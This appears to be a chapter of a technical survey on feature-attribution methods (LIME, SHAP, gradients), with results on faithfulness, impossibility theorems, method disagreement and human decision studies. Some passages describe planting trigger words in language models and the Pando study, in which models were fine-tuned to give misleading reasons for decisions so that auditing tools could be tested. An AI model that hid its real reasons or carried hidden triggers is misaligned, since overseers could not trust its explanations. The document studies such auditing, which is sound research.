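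They also fine-tuned a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, and measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. Removing one word at a time scored a perfect 1.00, permutation sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and KernelSHAP 0.14. This test favors removing one word at a time, because a single word determines the response. If the prompt had contained two words that could each trigger the response, removing either one alone would have changed nothing, and both would have scored zero. In another version of the model, which responded less reliably to the trigger, no method scored above 0.08. A low score can therefore mean that the model didn't learn the rule properly, rather than that the attribution is wrong.

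The output scale matters here too. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* used 86 planted rules to test five language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options. For rules that either of two triggers could satisfy, KernelSHAP found between 57 and 82 per cent of the planted interactions, depending on the model, when it explained probabilities, and between 89 and 100 per cent when it explained log-odds from the same queries.

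### Pando

Researchers can also plant a rule in a model to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violated a policy. Each input had ten named fields, such as price and colour, and a hidden decision tree determined the right answer from one to four of them. They kept only models that followed their tree in more than 95 per cent of test cases.

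They wanted to know whether tools that read a model's internals reveal anything an auditor couldn't learn by asking the model. They trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each decision, and a third to give a false reason based on fields the tree did not use. They trained the rest only to answer yes or no.

For each model, an agent received ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from them, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. Some agents also received either the output of an interpretability tool or the model's own stated reason. To get the reason, Zhong and colleagues started the model's reply with its answer and the word "because" and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of decisions the agents predicted correctly.

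| Added to the ten answers | Models with no explanation training | Models with faithful explanations | Models with misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| the model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| relevance patching, a modified gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| sparse autoencoders, which split the network's activity into simpler parts | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
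| circuit tracing, which follows influences through the network | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models' own explanations were faithful, they were as useful as or better than every tool that read the models' internals. When explanations were absent or misleading, gradient-based attribution added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, while the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues trace this difference to what the tools measure. Gradient scores varied mainly with whether a field affected the decision, while several of the other tools' scores varied more with which field it was, whether or not the model used it.

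At least part of what the gradients supplied was also available from a better analysis of the same ten answers. A simple program sampled decision trees, kept those consistent with the answers and combined their votes. It predicted 77.1 per cent of decisions without explanation training, 76.3 per cent with faithful explanations and 78.5 per cent with misleading ones. The program had no access to internals, but it did know that the rule was a tree, which a real auditor wouldn't.

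The advantage of relevance patching depended on the number of examples and the complexity of the rule. It added about 10 points with only three examples, and less as the number of examples increased. When rules used four fields, even the best agents predicted only about 61 per cent of decisions. An AI research agent then made 78 attempts to improve the method over about 25 hours, but raised accuracy by only one or two more points.

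The queries were random, so no agent could use earlier answers to choose its next query, which is much of what makes querying powerful. Given one input that gets a yes and another that gets a no, an agent could use the halving searches described earlier to find, in about four queries, a field that changes the answer. If the field is a number, the agent could then narrow down its threshold the same way. Ten random inputs usually differ from each other in most fields, so they rarely isolate the effect of one. Zhong and colleagues name adaptive querying as a natural next step, especially for complex rules. It remains untested whether it would remove the advantage of gradients or whether an agent with gradients would also choose better queries. None of the agents used LIME, SHAP or one-at-a-time removal, so *Pando* does not compare query-based attributions with internal ones.

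### A faithful explanation is not yet a better decision

*Pando* also measured how well the agents identified the fields in the hidden rule. For models without explanation training, relevance patching raised this score by 17 points but prediction accuracy by less than 5, because knowing the right fields doesn't reveal the thresholds. Human users also have to get from predicting the model to making a good decision. Studies often fail to separate whether the explanation matches the model, whether the user understands the model, and whether the user decides better, although one can happen without the others.

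A buyer who receives the exact Shapley values for the flat can still wrongly expect the price to fall by 65 if the flat were the reference's size. Another buyer may understand the house-price model perfectly and still pay too much because the model is wrong about the market. A third may know nothing about the model and do well by following its advice, if the advice is accurate. The user study of TalkToModel measured a different outcome, whether people could find the explanation they had been asked about.

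### LIME's experiments with people

The 2016 paper on LIME included three experiments with people. In the first, crowd workers compared two classifiers. One was the earlier classifier of newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism, and the other was trained on the same messages with many of the misleading words removed. The original classifier got 94.0 per cent of newsgroup messages right and the second got 88.6 per cent. On websites about religion, which neither had seen, the original got 57.3 per cent right and the second 69.0 per cent. The workers saw six-word explanations of six messages and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues tried two explanation methods and two ways of selecting the messages, with 100 people for each combination. People were good at picking the better classifier in all four groups, and did best with LIME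 and messages chosen to cover many important words.

In the second experiment, crowd workers improved the worse classifier by marking words in LIME's explanations that it should not use. Ten people worked on the first round, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each of them. Five new people then worked on each of the ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers. Over the three rounds, workers spent about 11 minutes per classifier in total and removed about 200 words. The final classifiers did much better on the websites, which the workers had never seen.

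Neither experiment had a group that saw the messages without explanations. People who know something about religion might recognise "Posting" as irrelevant in a plain list of frequent words, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to LIME.

The third experiment tested whether people could discover a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

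| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that the explanations improved understanding, since more than half of the students had missed the snow at first. Some of the change may come from seeing the pictures twice. The shortcut was unusually easy to recognise, because it covered a visible region of the picture and had an obvious name. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* mentions other research in which explanations did not reveal such misleading correlations.

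All three experiments concerned judgements about a classifier as a whole. They didn't test whether a doctor or loan officer who sees an explanation with each prediction makes better decisions about individual cases.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Later controlled studies have tested this directly, and their results are discouraging on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made yes-or-no decisions. The effects below are in standard deviations of the participants' accuracy.

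| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, compared with no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, compared with AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 means that a random person with explanations is more accurate than a random person with advice alone about 53 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the advice. Studies with a high risk of bias reported an effect of 0.28, so even the small average is probably too high. Feature attributions did slightly better than examples (0.07) and counterfactual explanations (−0.02), but the differences could easily be due to chance.

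Haag left out studies in which participants had to predict what the model would do, so the figures don't measure how well people understood the model. Results also vary between tasks, which the average doesn't show. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that compared advice with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

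### Following wrong advice

An explanation is most valuable when it helps the user notice that the model is wrong. But it can also make the error harder to notice, because the attribution for a wrong prediction looks as orderly as one for a correct prediction, and its numbers add up equally well. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice leads users to trust the advice when they shouldn't.

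Average accuracy can hide this over-reliance. Suppose a model gives correct yes-or-no advice in 80 per cent of cases, and a user accepts 80 per cent of both its correct and its incorrect advice. The user is then right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of cases. If explanations make the user accept 90 per cent of both kinds, the user is right in 74 per cent of cases but catches only a tenth of the model's errors instead of a fifth. A study has to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice to detect this.

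Studies of how explanations affect people's reliance on AI have produced mixed results. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews an experiment on predicting people's income, in which feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance when the AI was wrong. In another experiment, on stock trading, people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when its advice came with examples than when it came with feature-based explanations or rules. In some medical studies, explanations of incorrect advice had the desired effect of lowering clinicians' trust in the AI.

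People may need practice to tell the two cases apart. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared each team with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, which is a harder standard than Haag's. Teams given explanations but no feedback about the right answers did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner. Teams given both did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the interval from −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero.

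Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. The typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session and never told them the right answers, so they had little chance to learn which explanations accompany mistakes. But only ten of the 74 studies included feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so the difference between studies with and without feedback could have other causes.

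## What attributions cannot tell us about a model

Feedback may teach people to read attributions better, but it can't help them answer questions when the attribution doesn't contain the answer. The table shows four models with a single feature x. The reference is x = 0 and the explained input is x = 1, so each model's attribution is the difference between its outputs at those two points.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
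|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| the smaller of 1 and 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x − x² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

Three of the models have an attribution of 1, but raising the input from 1 to 1.1 increases the output of x, decreases that of 3x − 2x² and leaves the smaller of 1 and 2x unchanged. The model x − x² has an attribution of zero, even though its output changes with x. Querying a model once more, at 1.1, shows how its output responds to this change, which can't be determined from the attribution.

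### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same thing can happen with any attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the Shapley axiom of efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the whole gap, and linearity is the Shapley axiom of the same name. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal sampling meet both conditions. The theorem also requires that the model could be any function in a moderately rich class, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

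An additive model shows why the theorem holds for SHAP. In such a model, a feature's attribution depends only on the height of its curve at the input and the curve's average height over the references. We can bend the curve just beside the input so that it rises, falls or stays flat there, and the attribution stays the same as long as we offset any change in the average elsewhere on the curve.

Suppose a person uses some rule to judge from the attribution whether raising x would raise the output, and for an attribution of 1 the rule gives "yes" with probability p. The rule is then correct with probability p if the model is x, where the right answer is "yes", and with probability 1 − p if the model is 3x − 2x², where the right answer is "no". These two success rates add up to 1 whatever p is, the same total as for tossing a coin. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by doing no better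 than random guessing. They prove that the worst success rate over all models for which the answer is "yes" and the worst over all models for which it is "no" add up to at most 1.

The theorem covers several questions that people commonly use attributions to answer, including which way a rejected applicant should change a feature (recourse) and whether the model responds at all to a feature it should ignore. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, attributions may still be informative about the models that people train in practice. But Bilodeau and colleagues note that attribution methods have also failed in many practical cases.

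The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients do, doesn't guarantee that an attribution method answers a question about the model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model about it, which can work better than many elaborate attribution methods. The program may already have computed the answer, since the queries it uses to calculate the flat's Shapley values include one for the flat's price without a station.

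The number of direct queries needed depends on how much the question covers. A single proposed change takes one query. A question about every value of x from 1 to 1.1 takes more, and the answer is certain only if something limits how fast the output can change. If the output cannot change by more than 5 per unit of x, queries spaced 0.01 apart determine all the values in between to within 0.025. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six features would take a million queries. Random sampling takes fewer but can miss rare responses. The 59 queries that can confirm an anchor have only a 6 per cent chance of finding a response that occurs in 0.1 per cent of cases.

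### What prior knowledge adds

We can learn more from an attribution if we already know something about the model. Suppose we know that raising x either never lowers the output or never raises it, whatever the other features are. Then if x is above its reference value and its Shapley value is positive, raising x further cannot lower the output. That assumption rules out 3x − 2x², the model that made the attribution misleading.

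Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, develop this idea into a general test. They start with all the functions that the model could be, and keep those that give the observed prediction. Then they keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step makes the set of functions less complex, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

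R(F) = average over random inputs and labels of [largest value, over f in F, of (1/n) × sum of σᵢ·f(xᵢ)]

Here F is the set of functions, x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The value is high if F always contains a function that matches the random labels well. If an explanation rules out a few functions but leaves this value unchanged, we learn little from it about how the model behaves elsewhere.

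A gradient is highly informative about a linear model because, together with one prediction, it determines the whole function. If an otherwise linear model may have tiny, steep ripples, the gradient is no longer informative, because it can reflect a ripple instead of the overall slope. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other explanations.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
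|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes and curvature are small |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | the output's rate of change is limited |
| SHAP or anchor | any decision tree | the tree is shallow |

The conclusion that local explanations provide no tangible information about complex black boxes is too strong outside the definition of "informative" it relies on. A counterfactual still gives a rejected applicant one change that the model would accept, even if it reveals nothing about other inputs. The definition also counts any drop in complexity, however small, as informative, so an explanation can meet it without answering the person's question.

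Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations alone can satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. They suggest that developers also disclose limits on how complex or changeable a model is, or supply explanations that hold for a whole region around the input. Someone who can only query the model cannot confirm a disclosed limit, because a narrow spike may lie between any two inputs they try. They have to trust the developer or get access to the model's internals.

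### The disagreement problem

People who use several attribution methods often get conflicting results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things. By disagreement they meant that the methods selected different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

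Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six methods disagreed. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, and the other four used gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news sentences and photographs.

For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk ratings from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the features for several defendants. KernelSHAP used all 128 subsets of the features and the other sampling methods ran until their results settled, so too few queries cannot explain the disagreement. The methods disagreed more on news sentences, where most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on what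 the methods scored. LIME and KernelSHAP scored image patches, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations of predictions about the defendants. When they thought a pair disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7 per cent of the cases where that was an option. Some of their reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was published recently, that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data better, or that an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when the explanation is meant to reveal whether the model has learned something unexpected.

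Krishna and colleagues report that, of the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their work, 12 (86 per cent) either used an arbitrary rule of thumb to resolve them or had no way of doing so. The other two used a measure of faithfulness. The sample is too small to support a precise percentage, but it shows that even experienced users had no agreed procedure.

### Different neighbourhoods

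Conflicting attributions can all be correct. Here are four attributions for the flat:

| Method | Area | Age | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.5 | −1 | 80 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 280 | −10 | 80 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| Shapley value | 65 | 20 | 75 |

Age has a negative score in two rows because another year would lower the price. It has a positive score in the other two because the flat is 20 years newer than the reference. The station scores highest in three rows, but area scores highest when the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which in effect compares the flat's area with zero.

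Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight methods in a common form. Each fits a linear surrogate g to the black box f by minimising

average loss(f, g) over altered inputs from a neighbourhood Z

The loss compares either the outputs of f and g or their gradients. The methods differ mainly in the neighbourhood, which determines the altered inputs.

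| Method | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Gradient | tiny random changes to all features |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | larger random changes to all features |
| Integrated gradients | the whole input multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | the whole input multiplied by a factor close to 1 |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | random sets of features switched off, with different weights |
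| Occlusion | one feature switched at a time |

This fits the pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. A majority vote among methods is therefore weak evidence, because three out of four methods may agree only because they make similar comparisons.

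Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this description. Let d be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any surrogate of the permitted kind can achieve. Every such surrogate then has an error of at least d for some input. So however well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its largest error is at least d in another neighbourhood that contains that input.

No straight line matches the model 3x − 2x² everywhere between 0 and 1.1. The line y = x is exact at 0 and 1 but wrong by 0.5 at x = 0.5. The line y = 2 − x has the right slope at 1 but is wrong by 2 at x = 0. Even the best line is wrong by about 0.30 somewhere in this range. The best explanation therefore depends on which changes to the input matter. If the black box is linear, one surrogate can fit everywhere.

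Han and colleagues also tested the methods on a neural network that predicted countries' life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features that each method ranked least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced these features with zero, the methods that switch features off or scale the input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Which method does best therefore depends partly on how the test alters the inputs, as it did when Covert and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels.

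For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend methods based on small additive changes, because these recover the coefficients of a linear model, while the others return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. This advice is good for someone who wants to know how the output responds to small changes, but bad for the buyer who wants to know why the flat costs 160 more than the reference, because a coefficient of −1 for age doesn't account for any part of that gap.

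### Equally good models with different explanations

A single attribution method can also give different results for models that predict about equally well. Many models can have nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*).

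Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, shows the effect on 10,000 simulated credit scores, which follow the formula

score = 850 + 2.5·history − 15·inquiries − 4·delinquencies − 100·utilization

Li trained several models to a low error and computed the typical size of each feature's SHAP value. The true values come from the formula. For example, a person's history differs from the mean by 12.5 on average, so the true value for history is 2.5 × 12.5 = 31.25.

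| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 23.7 |

The disagreement in this example is modest, because the ranking changes only for delinquencies and utilization, which are almost tied in the true formula. It can be much larger. *Signal or noise?* examined neural networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points were all accurate, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. The paper treats this as a problem with the attribution methods, though some of the variation may reflect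 real differences between the networks.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of features in order. The earlier example of two identical features shows why. One model returns x₁ and the other returns x₂, and their predictions are equal on all real data. A ranking that is faithful to both models must put x₁ first for one and x₂ first for the other, so it changes between equally good models. Declaring a tie keeps the ranking the same but leaves the pair unordered. The paper includes a computer-checked proof and recommends averaging attributions over many models, which in this example would give each feature half the credit.

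Li also prefers a set of explanations to a single one. In Li's method, language-model agents write explanations in ordinary language, use them to make predictions and revise them when the predictions are poor. This improved accuracy in predicting customer churn, patient survival and clicks on a streaming platform. But Li defines a faithful explanation as one that matches the true pattern in the data rather than a given model. By that standard, an exact account of a model that has learned the wrong pattern is unfaithful.

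Whether to explain a single model or a set of models therefore depends on the question. A scientist who wants to know which features carry information about a disease should distrust a result that appears in only one of many equally accurate models. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation of the model that made the decision, because an average over models the bank never used could hide the actual reason.

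### From the model to the world

An attribution for the flat can lead a buyer to three quite different claims about the station.

| Claim | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature moved the output | The station accounts for 75 of the gap of 160 | an attribution with a stated reference and value function |
| The model would respond to a change | Without a station, the model would price the flat 80 lower | a query with the changed input |
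| A change in the world would change the outcome | Closing the station would lower the flat's sale price | an experiment, or data combined with causal assumptions |

Queries can support the claims about the output and the model's response, but not the claim about the sale price. In two cities, flats near a station might sell for 80 thousand more than otherwise similar flats. In the first city, buyers pay extra for a short walk to the train. In the second, buyers don't care about trains, but the railway company built its stations in districts that were already expensive for other reasons. If the sales records are the same, training produces the same model for both cities, so every query and anything computed from the answers will also be the same. But closing a station would lower prices only in the first city.

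Sarpong and Commey say that mistaking attributions for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. They note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which people rarely state and which seldom hold. The causal value functions described earlier make such assumptions explicit in a diagram but don't test them. If the training data come from a randomised experiment, the model's response to a changed input may approximate the real effect, but the evidence for causation comes from the experiment rather than from querying the model.

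A feature can matter to a model without being statistically related to the outcome. Suppose a sensor's reading equals the true temperature plus an error, and a second column records the error. A model that subtracts the error from the reading predicts the temperature perfectly. The error is unrelated to the temperature, but it gets a non-zero attribution whenever it differs from its reference value. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and permutation importance all assign importance to suppressors, and treats this as a failing of the methods.

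The attribution correctly describes the model, which would predict worse without the error column. It misleads only if someone takes it as a statement about the world. If a user raises the error column by one degree and leaves the reading alone, the prediction falls by one degree. If the sensor's real error rises by one degree, the reading rises too, so the prediction stays the same. The true temperature doesn't change in either case.

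### What a report of an attribution should state

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They organise their survey around five choices: the value function, the reference, the path between reference and input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing a quantity back through a network. The last choice applies only to methods that use a model's internals.

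Readers of an attribution based on queries also need to know which output it explains and how precise it is.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | predicted price, in thousands |
| Features | area, age, station |
| Reference | a flat of 60 square metres, 30 years old, no station nearby |
| Value function | absent features take the reference's values |
| Summary of the effects | Shapley values |
| Sampling | none, all eight coalitions |
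| Query budget | eight model calls |
| Error | no sampling error |
| Result | area 65, age 20, station 75, including an interaction of 10 between area and station |

Reports on larger models need more detail. If the program samples coalitions, the report should give their number, the method for choosing them and an interval for each share. If the program fills in absent features from a data set, the report should identify the rows and state whether the interval includes the variation from choosing different rows. For LIME, the report should give the kernel width, the bins and the surrogate's fit. For a language model, it should explain how the program removed parts of the prompt and turned the answer into a number.

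A developer can fill in every item correctly and still mislead people by choosing a convenient reference. If a lender's model lowers women's scores, an attribution for a rejected woman gives her sex a share of zero when the reference is another woman. Replacing the reference with an otherwise identical man reveals the effect. Developers should therefore choose the reference before they see the results and report any others they tried.
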